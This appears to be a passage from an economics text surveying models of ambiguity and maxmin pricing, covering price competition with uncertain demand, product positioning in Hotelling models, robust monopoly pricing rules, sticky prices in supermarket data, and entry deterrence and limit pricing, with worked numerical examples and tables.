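When goods are identical, the cheapest seller takes the whole market. Routledge and Edwards (2019), in *Ambiguity and price competition*, study such a market when demand and costs are uncertain. Each seller must serve every customer who comes at its price, and each extra unit costs more to make than the last.

A seller can tell some states apart but not others, and must charge the same price in states it cannot tell apart. It knows its own costs and the probability of each group of states it cannot tell apart, but has no probabilities within a group. Its set of priors therefore contains every distribution that fits its information, and it values a price by the lowest profit in each group.

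Sellers who tie at the lowest price may split the customers in fixed shares, which need not be equal. A random draw may instead pick one of them to serve everyone.

Rising marginal costs create a range of equilibrium prices even without uncertainty. Suppose two sellers share customers equally, demand is 10 − p, and q units cost q² to make. A seller breaks even at a price of 3.33 if it serves half the market and at 5 if it serves the whole market. Any price between these is an equilibrium when both sellers charge it, because a seller that raised its price would lose all its customers, and one that cut its price would have to serve the whole market at a loss.

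Demand, costs and the rule for ties all affect this range:

- If demand is 20 − p, the range moves up to 6.67–10.
- If unit cost is constant, the two break-even prices coincide and the range shrinks to a single price.
- If one seller gets 60 per cent of the customers, the bottom of the range rises from 3.33 to 3.75, because that seller needs a higher price to cover its costs.
- If a random draw decides who serves everyone, a tie no longer spreads the costs, and sellers charge 5.

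In one of Routledge and Edwards's examples, demand is either 10 − p or 11 − p, the shares are 60 and 40 per cent, and only one seller knows the state. The price ranges for the two states overlap between 4.13 and 5, and any common price in the overlap is an equilibrium. This result does not depend on pessimism, because undercutting would lose money in both states.

Pessimism matters when the ranges do not overlap. Suppose two sellers do not know whether demand is 10 − p or 20 − p. If both charge 8, they share customers equally, and each earns 7 when demand is low and 12 when it is high. A seller that charged slightly less would earn about 12 when demand is low but make a loss of about 48 when it is high. A maxmin seller therefore keeps its price at 8, whereas a seller that maximised expected profit would undercut if it thought the probability of high demand was below 1/13.

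Maxmin sellers in this example cannot sustain a common price below 6.67, because they would make a loss if demand were high. Sellers who thought the two states equally likely could sustain prices as low as 5.92. Caution raises the lowest sustainable price here because sellers fear having to serve too many customers at a low price, whereas firms in the model with differentiated goods feared having too few customers.

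Routledge and Edwards prove that an equilibrium exists if all sellers have the same costs and at least two sellers have each kind of information. Without the second condition, a seller might want to charge just below its rivals' price, but would have no best price because it could always charge slightly more and still undercut them. With fixed shares, there are infinitely many equilibria.

In another of their examples, four sellers each have costs of q². Sellers 1 and 2 cannot tell low demand from medium, and sellers 3 and 4 cannot tell medium from high. The following prices form an equilibrium.

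| Demand | Price of sellers 1 and 2 | Price of sellers 3 and 4 | Who sells |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 − p | 8 | 4 | Sellers 3 and 4 |
| 20 − p | 8 | 12 | Sellers 1 and 2 |
| 30 − p | 12 | 12 | All four |

When demand is low or medium, the same good has two prices, though only the lower one attracts buyers. *Information, Bertrand–Edgeworth competition and the law of one price* (Edwards and Routledge, 2022) studies sellers with limited capacity and again finds that they may charge different prices for identical goods.

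The maxmin rule makes such equilibria easy to construct, because a seller will not undercut if doing so would lose money in even one state it considers possible. But the rule leaves sellers indifferent between many prices. When sellers 3 and 4 know only that demand is medium or high, their worst-case profit is zero at a price of 12 and at any higher price. Routledge and Edwards acknowledge that their results do not show which of the many equilibria is most convincing.

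### Choosing a product when tastes are ambiguous

Firms usually choose a product's design before its price, and often before they know what customers want. *Product differentiation decisions under ambiguous consumer demand and pessimistic expectations* (Król, 2011) studies this choice using a version of Harold Hotelling's 1929 model, in which products and tastes are points on a line.

Two firms choose positions x₁ and x₂, with x₁ on the left. Consumers' tastes are spread evenly over an interval of length 1 with midpoint M. Each consumer buys one unit, and a consumer with taste s who buys from firm i bears a total disutility of pᵢ + t(s − xᵢ)², where pᵢ is firm i's price and the second term measures how poorly the product fits. When choosing positions, the firms know only that M lies between −L and L, where L is at most 1/2. They then learn M and set prices. Production costs nothing.

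With t = 1, the price stage gives the left-hand firm a profit of

(x₂ − x₁)(3 − 2M + x₁ + x₂)² / 18.

Moving away from the rival raises both firms' prices but gives up customers. A maxmin firm on the left plans for M = L, where tastes are as far to the right as possible. Setting the derivative of its profit with respect to x₁ to zero gives 2(x₂ − x₁) = 3 − 2L + x₁ + x₂. The firm on the right plans for M = −L, so the equilibrium is symmetric. Then x₁ + x₂ = 0, and the products are 3/2 − L apart.

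Meagher and Zauner solved the expected-profit version in 2004. The table compares the distances, where σ² is the variance of M. The numbers are for L = 0.5 and, in the expected-profit case, for equally likely values of M.

| Firms | Distance between products | Distance at L = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Know M | 3/2 | 1.50 |
| Maximise expected profit | 3/2 + 2σ²/3 | 1.56 |
| Maxmin | 3/2 − L | 1.00 |
| Plan only for the best case | 3/2 + L | 2.00 |

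More uncertainty leads expected-profit firms to move their products further apart, but leads maxmin firms to move theirs closer together. An expected-profit firm is willing to move outwards because tastes may shift towards it, and the greater distance keeps prices high. A maxmin firm plans for tastes to shift towards its rival, so it moves closer to the rival to lose fewer customers if they do. The two maxmin firms plan for opposite shifts, which cannot both happen. Król notes that firms with a common prior would never place their products as close together as maxmin firms do at L = 0.5.

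Prices fall in proportion to the distance. If M is 0, each firm charges 1.50 if it knew M in advance and 1.00 under the maxmin rule. Products also suit consumers better, so consumers' average total cost, which is the price plus the cost of poor fit, falls from 1.77 to 1.08.

Król's firms have no probabilities at all for M. A firm with a new product may have sales data on similar products, and may trust them only in part. In Kauffeldt and Wiesenfarth (2014), in *Confidence, Pessimism and their Impact on Product Differentiation in a Hotelling Model*, firms hold neo-additive beliefs, with a best estimate whose mean is zero. For t = 1 and λ = 0, the distance is

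[9 + 4(1−γ)σ² + 4γL² − 12γL] / (6 − 4γL).

With L = 0.5 and a uniform best estimate, the distance between the products falls from 1.56 at γ = 0 to 1.48 at γ = 0.2 and 1.33 at γ = 0.5. When γ is 1/7, the products are as far apart as they would be if firms knew M. They are further apart when γ is lower and closer together when it is higher. Kauffeldt and Wiesenfarth also find that the variance of the best estimate matters less when firms trust that estimate less.

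### Ambiguity about price sensitivity

Firms may also be unsure about t. When t is low, customers switch more readily to a cheaper product, which makes price competition fiercer. Król finds that ambiguity about t affects where firms place their products, even though its value has no effect when firms know it.

Suppose firms use the α-maxmin rule with a weight of 0.8 on the worst case, and L = 0.5. The distance between them is 1.33 if t is 1, but 1.50 if t could be anything from 0.5 to 1. With t uncertain, worst-case profits are so low that moving closer to the rival does little to raise them. The firms therefore focus more on the best case, which favours moving apart. Pure maxmin firms ignore the best case, so their distance remains 1.

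If firms must set prices before they learn M and t, ambiguity about t can also lead them to match each other's prices. A firm that charges more than its rival fears a low t, because its customers would switch easily. A firm that charges less fears a high t, because few customers would switch to it. Suppose the products are at −0.5 and 0.5, L is 0.25 and t lies between 0.5 and 1. Maxmin firms then have an equilibrium at every common price from 0.25 to 0.50. With L = 0, the range is 0.50 to 1.00, so ambiguity about tastes again lowers prices.

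Król illustrates this with bookmakers, whose odds on a horse race differ for most of the betting period but converge shortly before the start, when bettors' preferences become harder to predict. This fits the model, but odds would also converge if bettors found them easier to compare at that stage.

### When a firm gains from its own pessimism

An owner would want a pessimistic manager rather than an optimistic one to choose a product's position. Król shows that when a firm becomes more pessimistic, it positions its product closer to its rival's, and the rival responds by moving its own product away. The pessimistic firm then earns more, whatever consumers' tastes turn out to be.

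The next table gives the profits of the left and right firms, in that order, when L = 0.5 and M turns out to be 0. A pessimist plans only for the worst case, and an optimist plans only for the best case.

| | Right firm optimistic | Right firm pessimistic |
|---|---|---|
| Left firm optimistic | 1.00, 1.00 | 0.33, 1.33 |
| Left firm pessimistic | 1.33, 0.33 | 0.50, 0.50 |

Each firm earns more as a pessimist whatever the other does, but two pessimists earn half as much as two optimists. The firms therefore face a prisoners' dilemma, like that of two owners who both hire optimists under quantity competition. In both cases the manager's attitude leads the firm to take more of the market and its rival to accept less. Król suggests that a firm could commit itself to pessimism by appointing a cautious chief executive, or by leaving itself at risk of bankruptcy if it suddenly lost customers.

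## How does a maxmin firm set a price when it does not know demand?

A seller with no rivals still faces ambiguity if it does not know what customers will pay. Its maxmin price depends heavily on what it does know about demand. If it knows only the range of buyers' values, it charges the lowest value in the range. With more information, it may charge much more.

### A buyer whose value lies in a range

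Suppose a seller has one unit to sell to one buyer, and production costs nothing. The buyer values the product at v and buys if the price p is no higher than v. The seller knows only that v lies between 0.4 and 1, so its set of priors contains every distribution on that range.

At any price above 0.4, the worst-case prior is that the buyer's value v is certainly 0.4, so the seller earns nothing. A price of 0.4 always earns 0.4, so it is the maxmin price. A seller who thought all values from 0.4 to 1 were equally likely would charge 0.5 and expect to earn 0.417, only 0.017 more than the maxmin seller. But if the buyer's value turns out to be 1, the maxmin seller earns 0.6 less than the buyer would have paid.

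If the buyer's value v can be anything from 0 to 1, the guaranteed revenue is zero at every price, so the maxmin rule ranks all prices equally and gives the seller no guidance. *The Best of Many Robustness Criteria in Decision Making* (2024) describes maxmin pricing as trivial when the seller knows only the range, because the maxmin price is always the lowest value in the range.

### Minimising regret

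A seller can instead limit its regret, the same kind of loss that the compromise firms limited in the Cournot example. If it knew v, it would charge v, so its regret is v minus its revenue. Minimising the largest regret gives a definite answer even when v can be anything from 0 to 1.

With a fixed price p, regret is almost p if v is just below p, and 1 − p if v is 1. The best fixed price is therefore 0.5, with a largest regret of 0.5. The seller can do better by choosing its price at random. If g is the probability density of the price, regret at value v is

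v − ∫ p g(p) dp,

where the integral covers prices up to v. To keep regret constant as v rises, expected revenue must rise as fast as v, which requires v g(v) = 1. The density is therefore 1/p. Its total probability is one if prices run from 1/e, about 0.37, to 1. Expected revenue is then v − 1/e when v is at least 1/e, so regret is 1/e. For lower values the seller earns nothing, but its regret is only v.

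No other pricing rule has a lower maximum regret. Suppose the probability that v is at least p is 1/(ep) for every p from 1/e to 1. Each price in that range then earns 1/e on average, and no other price earns more. The average of v is 2/e, so average regret is at least 2/e − 1/e = 1/e under any pricing rule. Maximum regret is at least as large as average regret, so it is also at least 1/e.

Bergemann and Schlag (2008) found in *Pricing without Priors* that this kind of seller never charges prices close to zero, because losing buyers with low values cannot cause it much regret.

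*Robustness in Mechanism Design* (Hartline, 2026) compares both rules with a third, which maximises the lowest ratio of revenue to what the seller could have earned. The next table applies the three rules to the range from 0.4 to 1. Under the regret and ratio rules, the seller charges 0.4 with some probability and otherwise draws a higher price at random.

| Rule | Probability of charging 0.4 | Lowest expected revenue | Lowest ratio | Largest regret |
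|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maxmin | 1 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Minimax regret | 0.08 | 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.37 |
| Maxmin ratio | 0.52 | 0.21 | 0.52 | 0.48 |

Hartline notes that maxmin protects the seller when little revenue is at stake, while minimax regret does so when the most is at stake. The ratio rule guarantees the same share of the buyer's value, whatever that value is. Hartline prefers it when revenue could be on any scale, but its guarantee also shrinks as the range of possible values widens. If values run from 0.01 to 1, it guarantees 18 per cent of the buyer's value, compared with 1 per cent for maxmin.

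### Demand close to a model

Most sellers have some idea of demand beyond the range of buyers' values. Bergemann and Schlag (2011), in *Robust monopoly pricing*, assumed that the seller has a model distribution of those values and knows that the true distribution is close to it. They found that the seller sets a lower price than it would without uncertainty, whether it uses maxmin or minimax regret.

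They measured closeness by the Prohorov distance. A distance of ε allows every buyer's value to be ε lower than in the model and a share ε of buyers to drop out as well. Suppose values in the model are spread evenly from 0 to 1. The seller would charge 0.5 if it trusted the model. In the worst case, the share of buyers who accept a price p falls from 1 − p to 1 − p − 2ε, so the seller maximises p(1 − p − 2ε) and charges 0.5 − ε.

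At ε = 0.1, the maxmin price is 0.4 and guarantees 0.16 per buyer, while a price of 0.5 guarantees 0.15. If the model is right, the lower price earns 0.24 instead of 0.25. Charging 0.4 rather than 0.5 therefore raises the guarantee by only 0.01, and loses only 0.01 if the model is right. As ε rises to 0.5, both the maxmin price and its guarantee fall to zero.

According to the working paper by Bergemann and Schlag (2005), the regret-based price is always random, and its response to greater uncertainty depends on the curvature of the profit function, or how quickly profit falls as the price moves away from the best one. In the example, the neighbourhood contains every distribution on the range from 0 to 1 once ε reaches 1. The seller then draws its price from between 1/e and 1, as before, and charges 0.63 on average. That is more than the 0.5 it would charge without uncertainty, while the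 maxmin price falls to zero.

The best price depends on the shape of the set as well as its size. If the seller instead has a contaminated prior with pessimism weight γ, and buyers may value the product at nothing, the worst case multiplies expected revenue at every price by 1 − γ, so the best price is still 0.5. But if values are spread evenly from 0.4 to 1 under the best estimate and cannot be lower, every buyer will pay 0.4. The seller then drops its price from 0.5 to 0.4 when γ exceeds 0.04.

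Another common measure, the Wasserstein distance, is the average amount by which buyers' values must move to turn one distribution into the other. In the even-spread example, a distance of 0.005 is enough to move the tenth of buyers with values just above the price to just below it, and the best fixed price is then 0.45. The worst case now depends on the price, because the buyers whose values fall are those just above it, so the seller can protect itself by randomising the price. Ma, Lu and Long (2026), in *From Optimization to Satisficing*, note that a fixed price is optimal for a maxmin seller with Prohorov neighbourhoods, but find that a random price is optimal with Wasserstein ones.

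### Are maxmin prices too cautious?

Ma and colleagues object that a wide set of distributions makes the seller too conservative, while a narrow one may exclude the true distribution. A common reply is to restrict the set using facts a seller could plausibly know, such as the average value or how much values vary.

*Tight tail probability bounds for distribution-free decision making* (2020) cites a 2015 result by Nenad Kos and Matthias Messner that a seller who knows only the mean of buyers' values cannot guarantee any profit, because a tiny share of buyers with enormous values could account for the whole mean. This is impossible if the seller also knows that no value exceeds 1. With a mean of 0.5, the worst case at a price p below 0.5 is that some buyers have a value of 1 and the rest have values just below p. The share who buy is then (0.5 − p)/(1 − p). The best price is 0.29, which guarantees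 0.086 per buyer, whereas knowing only that values lie between 0 and 1 guarantees nothing.

*Distributionally robust monopoly pricing* (van Eck, Kleer and van Leeuwaarden, 2024) found that a maxmin seller who knows the variance of buyers' values, as well as their mean and range, switches from a low price to a high one when the variance is large enough. The next table shows the switch for values between 0 and 1 with a mean of 0.5.

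| Standard deviation of values | Maxmin price | Guaranteed revenue per buyer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| 0.2 | 0.27 | 0.15 |
| 0.3 | 0.24 | 0.10 |
| 0.4 | 0.58 | 0.17 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

When the standard deviation of buyers' values reaches 0.31, the seller's price jumps from about 0.23 to 0.45, because enough buyers must then have high values to make a high price worthwhile. At a standard deviation of 0.5, half the buyers must have a value of 0 and half a value of 1, so the seller knows demand exactly and charges 1. The cautious pricing in the simple examples therefore comes as much from the wide range of demand distributions the seller considers possible as from the maxmin rule. This argument assumes that the seller knows the variance, which is hard to estimate for a product with few sales.

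Ma and colleagues have the seller choose a revenue target instead of a set of distributions. If the true distribution differs from the model, revenue may fall short of the target by at most k times the Wasserstein distance between them, and the seller makes k as small as possible. In their simulations, this rule earned more than maxmin when most buyers had low values or the seller had plenty of data, and maxmin did better in other cases. But they also prove that the two rules lead to the same pricing policy for certain pairs of target and set size, so a seller that does not know how large a set to use may find it just as hard to choose a target.

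### When future customers differ from past ones

More data does not remove ambiguity if future customers may differ from past ones. *Safety-Performance Frontiers in Data-Driven Monopoly Pricing* (Feng, 2026) studies a seller who observes the values of past customers and wants to limit its regret.

One of Feng's examples shows the problem. Suppose 40 per cent of past customers valued the product at 0.5 and 60 per cent valued it at 1. The best price for these customers is 1. But suppose a fifth of future customers value the product at 0.95 instead of 1.

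| Price | Revenue if customers stay the same | Revenue if a fifth value it at 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 0.95 | 0.57 | 0.57 |

A 5 per cent discount costs the seller 0.03 if nothing changes and gains it 0.17 if the shift occurs. The shift lowers the average value by only 0.01, so it is small by the Wasserstein measure. But it removes a third of sales at the old price, so it is large by the Kolmogorov measure, which is the biggest change in the share of buyers at any price.

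If the seller is confident that changes will be small by the Kolmogorov measure, it can keep its regret low by charging the price that worked best in the past. Feng proves that protecting against Kolmogorov shifts limits how well the seller can protect against Wasserstein shifts. Under a Wasserstein shift of size ε, the lowest achievable worst-case regret is of order √ε. For a class of smooth demand curves, a seller that keeps its regret under Kolmogorov shifts within a fixed multiple of ε must accept a regret strictly above this minimum under Wasserstein shifts, even with unlimited data.

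### Why a firm returns to its old prices

A firm learns most about demand at the prices it has already charged. *Paralyzed by Fear* (Ilut, Valchev and Vincent, 2020) uses this idea to explain why firms often leave prices unchanged when their costs change.

In one model, a firm's sales depend on an unknown demand curve and on random noise. The firm has many priors, each with a different expected demand curve m(p), and does not assume that the curve has a particular shape. Here p is the logarithm of the price and m is the logarithm of sales. Each expected curve lies within a band around the true curve and has a slope between −(b+δ) and −(b−δ). The true slope is −b, so a 1 per cent price rise reduces sales by about b per cent.

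Suppose the firm has charged only p₀ and sold y₀ on average, again in logarithms. Under a given prior, its estimate of sales at another price p is

(1−w) m(p) + w [y₀ + m(p) − m(p₀)].

The weight w on past sales is between 0 and 1 and grows as the firm observes p₀ more often. The term in square brackets is past sales plus the expected change in demand between the two prices.

Under the worst-case prior, m(p) is at the bottom of the band and demand changes as unfavourably as possible when the price changes. If the firm considers raising its price, it fears that sales will fall steeply, with a slope of −(b+δ), and if it considers a cut, it fears that customers will hardly respond, with a slope of −(b−δ). Expected demand therefore has a kink at p₀, even though the true demand curve is smooth.

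The kink carries over to profit. If P₀ is the price in money and C the unit cost, raising the price by 1 per cent increases the profit on each unit by P₀/(P₀−C) per cent. A firm that knew demand would set this equal to b. With b = 6 and a cost of 1, it would charge 1.20. In the model, the supplement to *Paralyzed by Fear* shows that neither a small rise nor a small cut is worthwhile when

b − wδ < P₀/(P₀−C) < b + wδ.

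For example, with δ = 2 and w = 0.5, a firm charging 1.20 has no reason to make a small price change while its cost is between 0.96 and 1.03. If it has charged 1.20 more often and w is 0.8, the range widens to 0.93–1.04. A larger change in cost can still lead the firm to a different price, often another old price, because that price has its own kink.

Ilut and colleagues show that a firm that has charged only one price may gain from experimenting with a nearby price. Once it has sold well at two prices, it can learn more about one and return to the other if sales disappoint, so experimenting can make prices stickier.

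So far the model explains why a firm keeps its price steady relative to its competitors' prices, which it could do by raising its price with general inflation. But the firm observes those prices only occasionally and does not know how closely they follow inflation in the short run. If it raises its own price, it fears that theirs have fallen, so it keeps its money price fixed until it next checks. US consumer price data give some support to the assumption that the short-run link is uncertain. In three-year windows, the link between inflation in a single industry and overall inflation was statistically significant in only 11 per cent of cases at a one-month horizon, but in 69 per cent at two years.

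### How well does the model fit supermarket prices?

The 2016 draft of *Paralyzed by Fear*, by Ilut and colleagues, uses checkout scanner data from a set covering more than 2,000 US grocery stores and drugstores between 2001 and 2011. The sample includes six kinds of product, among them beer, cereal and yogurt, in nine cities. A typical product had only three different prices in half a year. Even when temporary sales are excluded, 48 per cent of price changes returned to a price charged in the previous six months.

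Ilut and colleagues estimated six parameters to match six statistics on prices, so a close fit to those statistics is unsurprising. In their 2019 presentation of *Paralyzed by Fear*, the model also came fairly close to other statistics that they had not used in the estimation.

| Statistic | Data | Model | Used to estimate the model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular prices that change in a given week | 10.8% | 10.5% | Yes |
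| Median size of a regular price change | 14.9% | 15.4% | Yes |
| Weeks at the most common price, in a 13-week window | 82.8% | 88.0% | No |
| Price changes that move to the most common price | 59.2% | 66.9% | No |
| Price changes that return to a price from the last 26 weeks | 48% | 41.4% | No |

The model also predicts that a firm will be reluctant to leave a price at which it has sold unusually well. The scanner data show this pattern, with an effect of about the predicted size. A fixed cost of changing prices would not by itself explain why firms return to old ones.

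The amount of ambiguity is harder to check. Ilut and colleagues compared their estimate with seven managers' sales forecasts for 248 new items at a skiwear company. The forecasts for an item varied by 37.6 per cent of their average, while the model's set of priors implies 31.6 per cent. The figures are close, but disagreement among seven people differs from one firm's inability to settle on a forecast.

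According to the 2016 draft, risk aversion could produce similar behaviour if firms thought the true demand curve might have kinks. Sticky prices alone therefore do not show that firms use the maxmin rule.

### Pricing a new product

A firm launching a new product has no old prices to return to, and its first price also determines what it learns. Handel and Misra (2015), in *Robust New Product Pricing*, studied a seller who sets a price in each of two periods and knows only a set of possible demand curves. They compared its introductory price with the price it would charge if it had only one period:

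- If all customers have the same value, the introductory price is higher.
- If customers differ and the seller has no prior information, the two prices are the same.
- If customers differ and the seller has some prior information, the introductory price is lower.

In the regret example, all customers place the same value on the product, between 0 and 1, and the seller uses fixed prices to minimise its largest total regret. With one period, it charges 0.50. With two, it starts at 0.57, then charges 0.67 if the product sells and 0.38 if it does not. Its largest regret over the two periods is 0.76, compared with 1 if it charged 0.50 both times. The seller can start high because a failed sale shows that the value is low, which leaves less to lose in the next period.

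Purchase records can also narrow the set of demand curves. In *Robust firm pricing with panel data* (Handel, Misra and Roberts, 2013), a firm uses repeated observations of the same customers to bound their preferences, then chooses its price by minimax regret. A customer who bought at 0.5 and refused at 0.7 values the good somewhere between the two, if their tastes have not changed. *Monopoly Pricing with Unknown Demand* (Weber, 2025) applies the ratio rule to new goods. Under Weber's assumptions, the seller can find a price's worst-case ratio by checking only the most extreme demand curves, which makes the best price easy to compute.

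### Learning about demand alongside rivals

Sellers who can change their prices frequently may not need a worst-case rule for long. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes a 2003 result by Robert Kleinberg and Tom Leighton for a seller who starts with almost no knowledge of demand and learns only whether each customer buys. If the values of T customers are drawn from a fixed distribution, the lowest achievable worst-case regret grows in proportion to √T. Over 10,000 customers, that is roughly the revenue from 100 of them. If an adversary chooses the values, regret grows faster, in proportion to T^(2/3).

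Learning demand is harder when rivals are also changing their prices. *Oblivious Learning and Collusive Pricing* (2026) compares sellers who include rivals' prices in their estimates of demand with sellers who ignore them. If all sellers ignore their rivals and gradually stop experimenting, prices settle at levels that depend on chance events. If they keep experimenting, prices approach the Nash level, but the experiments permanently reduce their revenue. Sellers who include rivals' prices learn the true demand curve and avoid this loss.

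These sellers estimate demand from data and do not use the maxmin rule. The results suggest that even with plenty of sales data, a seller may remain uncertain about demand because its estimates leave out its rivals.

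## When does pessimism keep a firm out of a market?

A pessimistic firm may stay out of a market even if it expects the firm already there to make room for it. Eichberger and colleagues show this with a game between an incumbent and a potential entrant. In other models the incumbent discourages entry by building capacity or charging a low price, and the entrant's pessimism can make these tactics cheaper or more effective.

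### The entry game

If the entrant stays out, it earns nothing and the incumbent earns a monopoly profit M. If it enters, the incumbent can accommodate it, in which case each firm earns D, or fight a price war, in which case each loses L. M is larger than D, and D and L are both positive. The table uses M = 10, D = 4 and L = 6, with the entrant's payoff first.

| | Incumbent accommodates | Incumbent fights |
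|---|---|---|
| Enter | 4, 4 | −6, −6 |
| Stay out | 0, 10 | 0, 10 |

The game has two Nash equilibria. In one, the entrant comes in and the incumbent accommodates. In the other, the entrant stays out because the incumbent would fight. Economists usually dismiss the second because the threat to fight is not credible. Once the entrant is in the market, the incumbent earns 4 by accommodating and loses 6 by fighting.

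Now suppose the entrant's best estimate is that the incumbent will certainly accommodate, but it puts a pessimism weight γ on a price war. Entry is then worth

(1−γ)D − γL,

so the entrant stays out if γ is at least D/(D+L). In the example, entry is worth 4 − 10γ and the threshold is 0.4. Above it, the incumbent would accommodate and the entrant stays out anyway, an outcome that is not a Nash equilibrium.

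In the standard equilibrium with entry, the entrant is sure there won't be a price war, so it enters whenever D is positive, however large L is. Under ambiguity, the sizes of both D and L matter. Doubling L from 6 to 12 lowers the threshold from 0.4 to 0.25. An extra set-up cost of 2 would instead reduce D from 4 to 2 and raise L from 6 to 8, halving the threshold to 0.2. Eichberger and colleagues point out that entrants usually have to spend heavily before they earn anything, and that firms know less about industries they are not yet in.

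A little ambiguity about entry is enough to make the incumbent drop its empty threat to fight. If the incumbent is certain that the entrant will stay out, it expects to earn 10 whether it plans to fight or to accommodate, so it has no reason to drop the threat. If it puts a weight of 0.05 on entry, planning to accommodate is worth 0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × 4 = 9.7 and planning to fight is worth 9.2. Accommodating is worth more at any positive weight, so the incumbent plans to accommodate. The entrant then enters if its γ is below the threshold and stays out if it is above.

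The objection that a rival would never choose the worst case is stronger here than in the Cournot model, because the incumbent can respond after seeing whether the entrant has come in. The entrant's caution makes sense only if the entrant doubts its own understanding of the incumbent's payoffs or doubts that the incumbent is rational.

### Tough incumbents and experience

An expected-profit model can also explain why firms stay out. Suppose some incumbents are tough, meaning that they gain by fighting. They may have very low costs, or they may face a series of potential entrants and want a reputation that deters later ones. If entrants know that a share t of incumbents is tough, the expected profit from entry is (1−t)D − tL. This is the earlier formula with t in place of γ, so entrants stay out if t is at least 0.4.

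Both accounts therefore predict that a larger L discourages entry. They make different predictions about the firms that still enter, perhaps because their costs are unusually low. If other firms stay out because half of all incumbents are tough, half of those that enter will face a price war, but if pessimism alone keeps the others out, every incumbent will accommodate.

The accounts also differ in how experience affects entry. If pessimism fades as entrants see incumbents accommodate, γ might fall from 0.5 to 0.3. The value of entry then rises from −1 to 1 and the firm enters. In the expected-profit account, entrants already know how many incumbents are tough, so seeing how more incumbents respond in other markets does not change their behaviour. They may still learn whether a particular incumbent is tough and enter markets where that incumbent has accommodated before.

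A rise in entry does not prove pessimism, though. A firm with a single prior that overestimated the share of tough incumbents would also become more willing to enter after seeing incumbents accommodate. If every potential entrant has a γ above 0.4, nobody enters, so nobody sees an incumbent accommodate and the pessimism can persist.

### Capacity and uncertain demand

Uncertainty by itself does not protect incumbents. In *Uncertainty and entry deterrence*, Maskin (1999) studied an incumbent that builds capacity before a rival decides whether to enter, with both firms maximising expected profit. Maskin found that small uncertainty about demand or costs either leaves the incumbent's choice unchanged or leads it to stop deterring entry.

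In Maskin's example, the price is 3 minus total output. Each unit of capacity costs 1, and each unit of output costs another 1. An entrant must build at least 0.2 units of capacity. If demand is certain, the incumbent can deter entry by building 0.8 units and earn 0.16, compared with 0.125 if it lets the entrant in.

Now suppose the 3 in the demand curve is equally likely to be 2/3 higher or 2/3 lower. When demand is low, an incumbent facing an entrant would leave some of its capacity idle, which supports the price. The price therefore falls less when demand is low than it rises when demand is high, and the entrant's expected profit would be positive if the incumbent had a capacity of 0.8. To deter entry, the incumbent would have to build 1.03 units, which would cut its own expected profit to 0.03, so it lets the entrant in.

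A pessimistic entrant can reverse this result. Suppose the incumbent ignores the threat of entry and builds its monopoly capacity of 0.5. An entrant with 0.2 units would earn 0.193 if demand were high and lose 0.073 if it were low. If its best estimate is that the two are equally likely, its expected profit is 0.06, but it values entry at 0.06(1−γ) − 0.073γ and stays out once γ reaches 0.45. The incumbent then earns the full monopoly profit of 0.25.

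### Limit pricing

An incumbent may also charge a low price to make the market look unattractive, which economists call limit pricing. In Paul Milgrom and John Roberts's 1982 model, the incumbent knows its own costs, but the potential entrant sees only the incumbent's behavior before entry. An efficient incumbent may set a price so low that an inefficient one could not afford to copy it. The entrant then learns the incumbent's costs from the price and enters exactly when it would with full information, so the low price deters no profitable entry.

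Limit pricing can deter profitable entry if incumbents with different costs charge the same price, because the entrant then cannot tell them apart. *Incomplete Information Games with Ambiguity Averse Players* (Hanany, Klibanoff and Mukerji, 2019) studies this case with an entrant that is unsure how likely each cost level is. The entrant knows the industry well enough to work out what an incumbent with given costs would charge, but as an outsider it lacks the evidence to assign a single probability to each cost level.

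The next example has the structure of their model. The price is 12 minus total output, and the incumbent's unit cost is 0, 3 or 6. The entrant has a unit cost of 3 and must pay 7 to set up. If it enters, it learns the incumbent's cost and the two firms compete in quantities.

| Incumbent's unit cost | Its monopoly price | Profit lost by charging 6 first | Later profit gained by deterring entry | Entrant's profit if it enters |
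|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 0 | 11 | −3 |
| 3 | 7.5 | 2.25 | 11.25 | 2 |
| 6 | 9 | 9 | 8 | 9 |

If a price of 6 deters entry, the medium-cost incumbent will charge it, giving up 2.25 now to gain 11.25 later. The high-cost incumbent will not, because it would give up 9 to gain only 8. An entrant that sees a price of 6 can therefore infer that the incumbent's cost is 0 or 3. If the entrant maximizes expected profit, it stays out when it thinks the probability of a cost of 3, given that price, is at most 0.6.

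### When ambiguity makes limit pricing easier

Hanany and colleagues assume that the entrant follows the smooth ambiguity model, which has maxmin as its limiting case. They prove that limit pricing is an equilibrium if the incumbent's incentives are as in the example and three conditions hold:

- At least one prior makes entry unprofitable after the low price.
- The entrant is sufficiently averse to ambiguity.
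- The priors can be ranked so that, from one to the next, each higher cost becomes more likely relative to each lower one.

Comparing two pairs of priors is the easiest way to see why the ranking is needed. In both pairs, the entrant considers the two priors equally likely to be correct, and it always enters when it sees a price of 9. The fourth column gives its expected profit before it sees any price, if it plans to stay out at a price of 6. The last column gives the change in that profit if it plans to enter at 6 as well.

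| Prior | Probabilities of costs 0, 3 and 6 | Can the pair be ranked? | Profit from staying out at 6 | Change from entering at 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.4, 0.4, 0.2 | Yes | 1.8 | −0.4 |
| A2 | 0.1, 0.4, 0.5 | Yes | 4.5 | 0.5 |
| B1 | 0.2, 0.6, 0.2 | No | 1.8 | 0.6 |
| B2 | 0.4, 0.1, 0.5 | No | 4.5 | −1.0 |

With pair A, an ambiguity-neutral entrant gains 0.05 on average by entering at 6, so limit pricing fails. A maxmin entrant plans for A1, where its profit is lowest. Entering at 6 would reduce that profit from 1.8 to 1.4, so it stays out and limit pricing works. An ambiguity aversion coefficient of about 0.08 is enough for limit pricing to work, according to the condition Hanany and colleagues derive in their online appendix.

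Pair B gives the opposite result, with ambiguity aversion making limit pricing harder. A neutral entrant would lose 0.2 on average by entering at 6, so limit pricing keeps it out. But a maxmin entrant plans for B1, under which high-cost incumbents are rare and medium-cost ones common. For this entrant, entering at 6 is a hedge, like the accessory in the launch example. It brings in money when the entrant would otherwise do worst, which raises the entrant's lowest expected profit from 1.8 to 2.4.

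When the priors can be ranked, ambiguity aversion also makes limit pricing less sensitive to the entrant's beliefs. With pair A, a neutral entrant stays out only if it gives A1 at least a 0.56 probability of being correct. With a coefficient of 0.9, a probability of 0.1 is enough. Hanany and colleagues show that enough ambiguity aversion can make the range of beliefs that support limit pricing as wide as one likes.

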